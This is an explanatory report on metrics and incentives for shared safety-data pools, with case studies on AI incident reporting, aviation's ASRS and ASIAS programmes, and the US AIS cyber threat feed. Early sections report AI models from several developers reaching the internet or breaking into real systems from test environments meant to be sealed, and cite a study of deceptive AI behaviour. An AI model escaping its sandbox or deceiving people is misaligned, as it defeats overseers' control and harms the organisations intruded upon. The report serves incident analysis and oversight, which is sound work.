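# Performance metrics and incentives for safety data shared across organisations

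## What a shared safety-data pool is and what can be measured about it

A shared safety-data pool is a collection of records about failures, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and test results. Several organisations contribute to it under common rules. Each shares part of what it knows about its own problems and can learn from the others' records. The best-known pool is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries. Hospitals, nuclear operators, computer-security teams and technology companies also have their own pools.

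Organisations pool safety data because serious failures are rare at any one of them and similar failures recur across them. In July 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents, involving six runs in all (Willison, 2026), or roughly one incident per 47,000 runs. A smaller developer with 10,000 runs and the same underlying rate would have about an 81% chance of seeing no incident, and so of having nothing to learn from. If ten such developers pooled their records, they would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one.

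That arithmetic assumes that incidents are independent, and these were not. All three arose in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. The companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks. Together, the announcements pointed to one badly configured test environment, but anyone reading them one at a time would have seen four developers losing control of powerful models, a problem that calls for a quite different remedy.

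Near misses strengthen the case for pooling safety data because they are much more common than serious harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. AI developers hold a lot of this kind of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes their failure logs as deep but siloed, with no breadth across the industry, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

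### Who takes part, and what they risk

A contributor runs several risks. Its report may embarrass it or become evidence in a lawsuit or an enforcement case. A description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker, and an account of how a system failed may show a competitor how the system works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, directly links concern about intellectual property to under-reporting. Individual employees also fear reprisal, and Wei and Heim report that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous.

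The pool operator, the body that receives, protects and analyses the data, holds every member's secrets in one place, so a single leak could stop members contributing. The operator may also face conflicting demands from members. Irregular was in a similar position, though it was not running a pool, because it knew of a fault that affected several clients. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to answer when asked whether other clients had the same problem.

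Readers, the members who draw on the pool, mostly risk wasting their time, although a company that has read a warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. A regulator that promises not to punish what it learns gives up evidence. It may also prefer not to ask for reports, since a large number of them can reflect badly on it. Wei and Heim take this as one reason to put a body without enforcement powers in charge, as the FAA did with NASA.

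These risks arise because people want incident data both for learning and for holding someone to account, and the two purposes conflict. People will report few incidents if they are fined for what they report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, therefore separates information sharing, which is continuous and runs in all directions, from incident reporting, in which a firm notifies an authority after a defined event. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare in practice.

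### Four kinds of metric

A contribution metric measures how many reports a member submits, how quickly it submits them and how complete they are. The count of two million ASRS reports is a contribution metric for a whole pool. Coverage, the share of real events that reach the pool, is more informative but requires an independent estimate of how many events occurred. Such an estimate exists for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and it implies that 91% of them are reported.

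Quality metrics measure whether a contribution is accurate, complete, new and usable. For example, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the FAA's wildlife-strike database, and staff added information to a further 7% of reports that had also arrived from other sources. An operator who tracks those two figures separately, rather than as a single count, can see how much of a contributor's work is new and how much adds to existing records.

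A use metric covers who reads the pooled data and what they change as a result. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The number of days between one company's warning and another company's completed check of its own logs would be a good use metric, and a pool operator could collect it for every warning it sends. Few pools publish such metrics. The Frontier Model Forum says a year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but doesn't say how many.

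Outcome metrics measure harm or risk in the world. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. This result is hard to interpret. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty to report may have deterred careless practice, in which case the companies need not have learned anything from one another. An outcome metric can change for reasons unrelated to the pool, and where disasters are rare it may not change for years. Contribution metrics are available every month, but the operator can learn little about safety from them.

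Milestones differ a little from these measures. A milestone is a checkable step that a pool or a member has promised to complete by a given date, such as signing an agreement or opening a reporting channel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades incident-reporting arrangements on yes-or-no conditions that would serve as milestones: an official channel exists, the rules explicitly cover near misses, and officials have published records of incidents they received or handled. The condition about published records is more useful than the other two, because an institution can open a channel that nobody uses.

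### The main incentives

Most incentives in use fall into seven types, which either reduce the burden of sharing or increase the reward for it.

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky by promising that nobody will use a good-faith report to punish the reporter, within stated limits. NASA strips identifying details from ASRS reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them in enforcement. Reporting can be mandatory under a safe harbour. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter. However, a safe harbour cannot give a busy organisation a reason to spend staff time on reports.

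Reciprocity rules give organisations a reason to contribute by making access depend on contribution. They are also the obvious answer to free-riding, which means drawing on a pool while giving little or nothing. Benchmarking works in a similar way, since the operator shows only contributors how their own figures compare with the group's.

Financial incentives can include payments, discounts on membership fees or cheaper insurance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists fees, tiered access and participation incentives among the matters to settle for an AI sharing centre. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers are well placed to run pools themselves, but concedes that they have historically withheld data that might give them an edge in pricing.

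Publicity is an inexpensive incentive for sharing safety data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near harms, has a leaderboard of submitters, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to encourage more reports. An operator can also use publicity as a punishment by naming the members who report late.

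The remaining two are penalties and expulsion. A fine requires a legal duty or a contract, and expulsion only deters members who value the pool. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for American railways, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, so a threat of expulsion would not have influenced the rest. Some of the 23 left because they thought the programme ineffective.

### Why a count of reports misleads

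Several of these incentives need a score, and the easiest score is the number of reports. Suppose two organisations belong to a pool.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share reported | 20% | 80% |
| Reports in the pool | 20 | 32 |

B has fewer than half as many incidents as A but looks worse because it files more reports. An operator who ranks members by number of reports and treats each report as a failure will punish B for being candid. If the operator treats reports as good citizenship, B deservedly ranks higher, but so would any organisation that reported more only because it had more incidents.

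The same confusion arises over time. Suppose A's true incidents fall from 100 to 80 and the share it reports doubles from 20% to 40%. Its reports then rise by 60%, from 20 to 32, so A looks worse on the chart even though it is safer and more honest than before.

The usual remedy is a denominator. A reporting rate is the number of reports divided by a measure of activity, such as flights, patient days or agent hours (hours of work by AI systems acting on their own). Write *N* for activity, *λ* for the true number of incidents per unit of activity and *p* for the share that the organisation reports. Then

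reports = *p* × *λ* × *N*, and reporting rate = *p* × *λ*.

Division removes *N*, so a large organisation no longer looks dangerous merely for being large, but it doesn't change *p*, the share of incidents reported. If A and B each logged 10,000 agent hours, their true rates are 10 and 4 incidents per thousand hours, but their reported rates are 2 and 3.2, so B still wrongly looks worse. Because B reports four times as large a share of its incidents as A does, A would look worse only if its true rate were more than four times B's.

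If A had instead logged 50,000 hours, its true rate would be 2 per thousand, half of B's, and the reporting rates would be 0.4 for A and 3.2 for B. The reporting rates would then rank A and B correctly but make a twofold difference look eightfold.

An incident rate also depends on what people choose to count in the numerator and denominator. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. Anthropic's first review could be counted as three incidents or six runs, and Irregular would count all of it as part of one issue shared with three other companies. The denominator for that review is 141,006 runs, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a far larger one for the later search. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is fewer than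 one per 100 million.

Anthropic explained in its follow-up that the first scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The total rose because of the later search. Those who look harder for failures appear to have more of them, an error that statisticians of hospital infection call surveillance bias.

So a reporting rate is only as reliable as our knowledge of *p*, and for AI systems we know little about *p*. Criminologists call the gap between what happens and what anyone records the dark figure, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that this gap is structural in the record of AI misbehaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered cases of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on the social network X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without developers'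 internal records. Even victims may not know that an incident has happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

### Gaming

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone is honest. Gaming is improving a measured score without improving what the score stands for, and two old warnings predict it. The economist Charles Goodhart gave his at a conference in Sydney in 1975. British monetary policy had entered a new phase in 1971, which Goodhart (1984) calls troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Central banks had begun to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes best. The relationship then broke down, most of all for the measures they had picked. Goodhart said that any such regularity "will tend to collapse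 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and credits Strathern with the 1997 version that most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is more relevant here because it concerns people with something to gain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as saying that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell added that the indicator will then tend to distort the process it is meant to monitor. For a pool, this distortion is more serious than a corrupted score, because members who stop writing incidents down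 also lose the means to learn from them internally.

Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that some of the damage can occur without bad faith. If a metric *M* equals the true goal *G* plus random noise, choosing the highest *M* partly selects for noise, and the winner's *G* will on average be lower than its score. An annual prize for the best contributor would therefore partly reward luck.

Deliberate gaming of safety reports takes four forms:

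- Suppressing: the member knows of an incident and does not report it.
- Reclassifying: the member describes the incident so that it falls outside the reporting rule. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then left out breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key too. States that closed the loophole saw a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches.
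- Padding: the member files trivial reports, or splits one event into several.
- Fabricating: the member invents events, or causes harmless ones in order to report them. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

How contributors distort their reporting depends largely on whether the incentive penalises high counts, which encourages suppression and reclassification, or rewards them, which encourages padding and fabrication. A leaderboard like the AI Incident Database's could in principle be padded, though Sidhu and colleagues report no case of it. An operator can catch suppression only with a second source, such as victims, suppliers or an auditor with access to the logs. Padding reduces the share of new information per report, which is one reason to track a quality metric alongside every contribution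 metric.

### Small members

Much of the cost of reporting does not depend on the size of the member. Whether it files four reports a year or four hundred, a member needs a secure connection to the pool, a lawyer who understands the rules and somebody who knows the form. Suppose these cost $200,000 a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million, and 0.001% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A member that files four reports a year spends $50,000 on each, while one that files four hundred spends $500. Overlapping channels add to the work. The researchers interviewed for *FLARE-AI* often had to fill in many separate forms with largely the same information to reach everyone concerned.

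Small members also have the most to gain, since they see the fewest incidents of their own. A reciprocity rule that requires a fixed number of reports would therefore exclude the organisations that need the pool most, or push them to pad their submissions. Setting quotas and fees in proportion to activity reduces the problem, as does a single point of entry for reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already provides one for pollution and transport accidents, taking one report and passing it to whichever agencies need it.

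## Airlines: legal protection for reports and benchmarks for members

When an American airline crew drifts from its assigned altitude, up to three records of the mistake can reach a shared pool of safety data. The pilots can report it to ASRS, the confidential system that NASA runs, and to their own airline through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The aircraft's recorder also logs the flight, whether or not anyone files a report.

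### From the cockpit to the pool

ASRS takes reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes what NASA does with each report in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Experts screen it first and warn the people concerned if the hazard is critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, add standard codes and put the result in a database that anyone can search.

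A committee with members from the airline's management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept an ASAP report, looks for the underlying problem and arranges a correction. Pilots can also send a report to ASRS through ASAP. Air traffic controllers have a parallel programme, and another scheme matches a pilot's report with a controller's report of the same event.

In flight-data monitoring, which the industry calls flight operational quality assurance, airlines routinely download data from flight recorders and look for events such as unstable approaches, so the data does not depend on anyone's candour. It can still be incomplete. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that one airline told auditors it captured only 60 to 75% of the data it generated each month because it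 lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined these airline records with radar tracks, weather and other public data. MITRE, a corporation that runs a federally funded research centre for the FAA, holds the airlines' data. Airlines remove crew and company names before sending their records. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and keeps ownership of its data, which other members cannot open directly. A board drawn from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every study.

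The airlines were slow to trust this arrangement. The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines initially refused to provide data unless it stayed on servers in their own data centres, which slowed analysis. They later agreed to a central store. In 2015, eight years after the start, members also agreed to let MITRE link the records of a single flight, so that an analyst could read a pilot's account beside the recorder data and the radar track.

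### What the safe harbour covers

The ban on using ASRS reports in enforcement has exceptions for accidents and criminal offences. The ban covers only the report itself, so an inspector who learns of the same event from radar can still open a case.

ASAP protection begins when the committee accepts the report. From then on nobody can use the report as the basis for disciplinary action, and federal rules shield it from public disclosure. The NTSB lists the conditions for acceptance:

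- The report must be timely, and detailed enough for a third party to evaluate.
- Any breach of the rules must be inadvertent and must not involve gross negligence.
- The event must not appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification.

ASIAS protects airline data through its members' agreements. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports an interview with a MITRE engineer, who said that members may use the data only for safety, never for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes. MITRE's role adds protection because the FAA does not possess the airline data, so nobody can obtain it from the FAA with a freedom-of-information request.

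A safe harbour this wide can be criticised for letting people off. AIN's *DOT IG ASAP Needs Work* (2009) reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General raised a similar concern in a 2009 audit. The auditors called ASAP potentially valuable but found inconsistent use and potential abuse. They asked the FAA to stress that the programme is not an amnesty, and to make inspectors examine safety concerns that are reported repeatedly. The second request seems more useful, because repeated protected reports about one problem may mean that the staff are honest and the correction has failed, and an inspector can check the correction without punishing anyone.

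### What members get back

Since 2010 ASIAS has offered airlines benchmarks against a de-identified industry norm. MITRE staff told the DOT Office of Inspector General that benchmarking was the main intended use of the members' web portal. An airline can see whether it has more unstable approaches than its peers without being identified to them. There is no public ranking that it could improve by hiding events, but nobody outside can press it to act if it ignores a poor result. The figures also arrive late. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear.

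MITRE applies the same method to data quality. Members can see how the quality of their submissions compares with that of other members' submissions. If a sensor is faulty or a download is bad, MITRE can only ask the airline to fix it.

Members also help decide what happens to a finding. A working group evaluates a possible hazard, and the board may then approve a deeper "directed study". The results go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry. CAST can adopt a safety enhancement, which is a voluntary change to training, procedures or equipment. ASIAS metrics then track whether the change is working.

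The first such study concerned terrain alarms in Northern California. Pilots were reporting more alarms that they thought wrong or overcautious, and crews who hear many false alarms may ignore a real one. Analysts combined several data sources to find what set off the alarms, then looked for other places with the same pattern. CAST adopted three enhancements as a result. Other problems took much longer. According to ASIAS, a decade of work ended in 2022 with a new approach path at Denver, designed to keep aircraft landing on parallel runways further apart.

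The 2013 audit gives a rare measure of how shared data is used. Five of the 76 safety enhancements CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. That share is modest, but it does not count the work of monitoring the other 71. A year later, CAST adopted its first enhancements based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident to prompt them.

Outcome metrics are weaker evidence of the pool's effect than they appear. In the MITRE article *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum recalls that CAST cut the fatality risk of American commercial flying by 83% in its first ten years. But CAST began in 1997 and reported that result in the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting, so the pool cannot have caused the reduction.

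### What the membership counts show

| Date | Airlines | Other members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4, 7 or 11 | none given | McCollum; ASIAS; DOT Office of Inspector General |
| 2013 | 44 | 2 corporate operators, 2 flight schools | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| August 2015 | 45 | 15 business operators | Rosenkrans |
| March 2020 | 45 | 98 corporate and business operators | FAA |
| 2024 | 45 | 15 helicopter and over 150 general aviation organisations | NTSB |

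The sources disagree about how many members the programme had at the start. In different accounts, four airlines "initially agreed" to share data, seven signed memoranda, and MITRE took over a programme with 11 members, six of which remained in 2013.

The number of member airlines has barely changed since 2013, and it is a poor measure of coverage because mergers can reduce it without removing any flights. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) counted 41 members in September 2020. According to the FAA, they flew 99% of air carrier operations, up from 95% in 2013.

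Share of operations is a better measure, but it also measures membership rather than the data members send. In 2013 the members flew 95% of airline operations, but the pool held recorder data for only about 41%, and only 24 of the 44 airlines were submitting it. Some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year were missing altogether. Written reports came mostly from pilots, with far fewer from mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew, so the pool could miss a hazard that mechanics notice first.

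### Inspectors without access

The FAA's own safety inspectors do not have access to the shared data. In 2013 the agency had about 70 accounts with access to confidential ASIAS data, mostly for people on its boards and working groups, and it did not let inspectors use the data to oversee airlines. Agency officials said that airlines had never supplied the data for that purpose.

The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that national trends from the confidential data would improve oversight. The share falls to 45% of everyone who replied, partly because more than a third of them had never heard of ASIAS.

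They argued that inspectors who know about problems with an aircraft type elsewhere can look for them at the airlines they oversee. However, airlines might send less data if they expected inspectors to read it. To address both points, the auditors asked only for aggregated, de-identified trends. This would protect most contributors, but a trend for an aircraft type that only one or two airlines fly would be easy to trace.

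The FAA accepted the recommendations. It had already promised to communicate trends to inspectors by December 2010, then postponed this to December 2015. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that inspectors still had no access to national trends.

The FAA's work on prediction also fell behind schedule. The agency wanted ASIAS to identify risks before they led to accidents, and its January 2013 plan set out steps through 2018. One step, due in 2014, was automated detection of unusual patterns in the precursors of events such as loss of separation between aircraft. At the time of the 2021 audit, the FAA did not expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025. The audit also found that the FAA lacked a robust process for prioritising requests for analysis, a problem that more data would make worse.

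### The near misses at Washington National

On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Over the following weeks, ASIAS gave investigators a count of earlier encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

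The larger number needs some care. It amounts to 1.6% of 944,179 commercial operations, and radar does not show whether the pilots had agreed to keep each other in sight, which the rules allow. The 85 closer encounters, about two a month, are harder to explain away. Other sources gave very different totals, as the NTSB found:

| Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Average frequency |
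|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet (ASIAS) | 390 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet (a separate FAA radar system) | 66 a month |
| Within 500 feet (the same system) | 5.6 a month |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 18 a year |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 8 a year |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2 a year |
| ASRS reports | 0.9 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | none |

The rows cover different periods, so dividing one by another would not give a reporting rate. A rate would also need an agreed definition of a close encounter, but *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the Board, notes that the FAA had no standard one and that successive estimates conflicted. Still, every civilian source contained some warning. The written reports described helicopters above their permitted altitude, missed traffic warnings and evasive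 manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33, where the jet was heading.

The FAA and ASIAS had been monitoring collision risk across the country before the accident, and Washington National was not an outlier in their analyses. The analyses combined all traffic at each airport, so the helicopter traffic did not stand out. Data from airliners' collision-avoidance systems would also have been reassuring. These systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously near. From 2020 to 2025 they issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights around Washington National, against 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. This rate had a proper denominator and a national benchmark, but it excluded encounters near the runways, where the collision happened, because the systems withhold these instructions close to the ground.

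The system gives a milder traffic warning at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record it.

The people best placed to act also lacked the figures. PSA and the pilots' and controllers' unions told investigators that they had not seen a heightened risk of such a collision in their data. Helicopter operators did not routinely learn when their aircraft had triggered an airliner's alarm. The Army unit had no programme for monitoring flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but nobody had funded it. The unit's pilots had also filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Radar data later showed that about half of the helicopter flights along the relevant stretch of river had exceeded the altitude limit at least once, although the empty Army database had made the record look clean.

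Before a crash, analysts face thousands of combinations of airport, runway and aircraft type, most of which will never produce an accident. That only partly excuses the FAA, because people had already pointed to this one. Local controllers and helicopter operators had formed a working group after an earlier near miss and proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the FAA did neither. Enough reports existed before the accident, since ASIAS could produce the count soon after it, but no one had the job of checking the group's warning against the radar data and responding to the group.

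The NTSB named the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor and made new recommendations in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and their locations, and notify those involved while the relevant data still exist. It asked the Army to monitor helicopter flight data and find out why its pilots do not use the reporting systems. The Inspector General is to audit whether air traffic facilities share data with outside operators, and publish the results.

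The FAA can publish radar tracks in a public database without changing the protection of pilots' confidential reports, because collecting the tracks doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit mistakes.

The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport after urgent recommendations in 2025, and followed with an interim final rule in January 2026. A month later, the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that a bill called the ALERT Act would not carry out many of the board's recommendations, including one to require cockpit equipment that displays nearby traffic.

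### Recruiting small operators

ASIAS had long been short of helicopter data. In 2013 the auditors gave the example of New York, where airliners cross the paths of business jets and helicopters, which were barely represented in ASIAS. The programme opened to general aviation (most flying outside the airlines and the military) that year and to helicopters in 2020.

Recruiters began with business aviation operators, who asked what they would gain and feared that someone would misuse their data. According to Rosenkrans (2015), joining was free, but members had to keep supplying at least one type of de-identified safety data, such as recorder data or written reports. This reciprocity rule required a kind of contribution rather than a quantity, so a company with a single aircraft could meet it without padding its submissions.

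In return, members could search airline metrics as well as their own, propose studies and attend InfoShare, a closed conference where airlines describe their problems to one another. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the safety committee of the National Business Aviation Association, called the conference probably the best part. He also used the portal to assess the risk of overrunning the runway at Chicago Midway and see which runways were worst.

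A small operator can learn little from its own flights. Charbonneau called 1,000 flights a year very busy for a business operator. At the national rate for collision-avoidance instructions, 21.7 per 10,000 flights, such an operator would expect about two a year. If its true rate were double that, it would still have roughly a 19% chance of seeing two or fewer in a year and noticing nothing wrong. Pooling data does not make the operator's own count less variable, so a benchmark remains a rough guide for it. The operator benefits more from learning about other operators' events, such as trouble that ten other crews have had at the same runway or a fault that has appeared elsewhere on the same model of jet.

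By 2020 airlines had contributed over 31 million flight records and business operators, who joined later, about 140,000. The newcomers had therefore supplied less than half of 1% of the records but could consult the rest. Airlines lose little from this uneven exchange, because sharing the data does not use it up and because they share airports and airspace with the newcomers.

Membership was free, but many business aircraft were too old to record flight data, or their owners could not afford the equipment. ASIAS therefore offered a phone and tablet app that records a flight, and a free online database where pilots can replay and analyse it. By 2020 the database held more than 500,000 flights. Most came from flight schools and university fleets, which already have many similar aircraft and someone to manage the data. Private owners, who have neither, supplied far fewer.

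## The US cyber threat feed: counting volume and losing contributors

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service through which the American government has exchanged data about cyber attacks with companies and public bodies since 2016. Participants don't have to contribute, whereas business aircraft operators must keep supplying data to stay in ASIAS. In 2018 only nine of the 252 AIS participants shared anything, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service, still distributed more than four million items that year.

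### How an indicator travels

A cyber threat indicator is information that helps a defender recognise an attack, such as an internet address used to spread malicious software or an email address used to send fraudulent messages. The legal definition also covers security vulnerabilities, ways of defeating security controls and the harm an attack has caused. Participants can also share defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a malicious address.

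DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a review by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, describes the route an indicator takes. Suppose a bank finds a malicious address in its logs:

1. The bank, which has signed the terms of use, writes the address in a standard machine-readable format and sends it over an encrypted connection.
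2. Software checks the file for personal information and passes doubtful cases to an analyst, who removes anything unrelated to the threat.
3. The service hides the bank's identity and sends the indicator to other participants' computers.
4. Each participant decides whether to block the address, investigate it or ignore it.

The service has a public collection for all participants, a federal collection for government agencies and a small one for companies with a separate collaboration agreement. The same indicator can appear in more than one collection. Some organisations receive indicators indirectly, through an industry sharing centre or a commercial security product, so the number of participants understates the number of recipients.

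Some indicators come from classified sources. Analysts remove the secret material before release, but the background may stay classified, so the recipient may get an address with no explanation of why it is dangerous.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields private companies from liability for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures, provided they follow its procedures, such as removing personal information not directly related to the threat. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), the Act also protects companies that monitor their own networks, or another organisation's with its written consent. It authorises companies to operate defensive measures but does not protect them from liability for doing so.

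Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists further protections. Companies that share threat data get an exemption from antitrust law, which might otherwise deter competitors from exchanging information. They keep legal privilege over what they share, and the government must treat their commercial information as confidential. The Act also overrides conflicting state law.

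This safe harbour differs from the aviation one because an indicator mostly describes what an attacker did, whereas a pilot's report may admit a mistake. The Act protects a company from liability for sharing data, but not for failing to keep the attacker out.

Legal protection did not produce many contributors. Nine participants shared indicators through AIS in 2018, up from two the year before. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) attributes part of the problem to smaller agencies and companies lacking the staff to convert their findings into the required format, although they could email a report. Some federal bodies were also reluctant to let data reach foreign participants. A liability shield addresses neither obstacle. Economists have also modelled why organisations may prefer to leave the sharing to others.

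### The fall of 93%

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for each year:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
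| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The volume shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the number of participants fell from 304 to 135. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* explains that the Inspector General's 2024 review gave different main causes for the two declines. Volume fell largely because a federal agency stopped sharing, citing "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system into AIS. Participation fell, among other reasons, because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

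CISA paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA planned an online marketplace to advertise the service but never launched it. Auditors repeatedly tried and failed to interview senior managers about the decision.

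The pause cannot explain most of the lost participants, because 154 of the 169 lost between 2020 and 2022 had gone by the end of 2021, before it began. The lack of a recruitment strategy could have contributed to the earlier losses, but the published explanations do not explain why participation halved in a single year.

Changes in participation also did not match changes in volume. In 2021 participation fell by 51% and volume by 18%. In 2022 participation fell by 10% and volume by 92%. In 2023 the service lost another third of its participants while volume rose by 30%.

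### When one contributor dominates

The missing federal data accounts for the collapse in 2022. One federal partner had supplied about nine million indicators in 2021, according to figures from the 2024 review cited in a commentary on it by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Another government body then took over and contributed 16,697 in 2022.

Subtracting these figures from the yearly totals leaves about 890,000 indicators from everyone else in 2021 and 793,000 in 2022. Because nine million is a rounded number, the count from everyone else could have shrunk or grown a little, but it did not fall by anything close to 92%.

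Let *L* be the volume from the largest contributor and *R* the volume from everyone else. The largest contributor's share is

*s* = *L* / (*L* + *R*).

If the dominant partner leaves and nobody else changes, the total falls by that partner's share, *s*. To restore the total, the others must multiply their combined output by 1 / (1 − *s*). In 2021 *s* was about 0.91, so they would have had to send roughly 11 times as much. If every other contributor had doubled its output that year, the total would have risen by only 9%, and the dominant partner could have cancelled the gain by sending 10% less.

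The recovery in 2024 had the same weakness. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the 4,955,678 items in that year's public collection and 83% of the 5,319,753 in the federal one, or about 4.4 million in each. Without the platform's items, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million, and growth on the previous year would have been roughly 40% instead of almost tenfold.

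The platform's contributions to the two collections were nearly identical, which suggests that most of its indicators were counted twice. According to the 2020 review, federal totals in earlier years included indicators that were also shared with private participants. The number of distinct indicators in 2024 may therefore have been little more than 5.3 million, about half the published figure.

A standard measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of all contributors' squared shares, gives the number of equal-sized contributors that would produce the same concentration. For AIS in 2024 that number was at most about 1.4, although 105 organisations were connected. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so its indicators may draw on many organisations' experience, but CISA would lose all of those indicators if that one connection closed.

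Large totals can also mislead people outside the agency. To illustrate what the Act achieved, WilmerHale cites a 3,900% increase in indicators shared with private organisations, from 300,000 in 2017 to 12 million in 2020. But the 2017 figure appears to cover only the private feed, while the 2020 figure appears to cover all the collections. Comparing the totals for all collections in both years gives an increase of about 595%.

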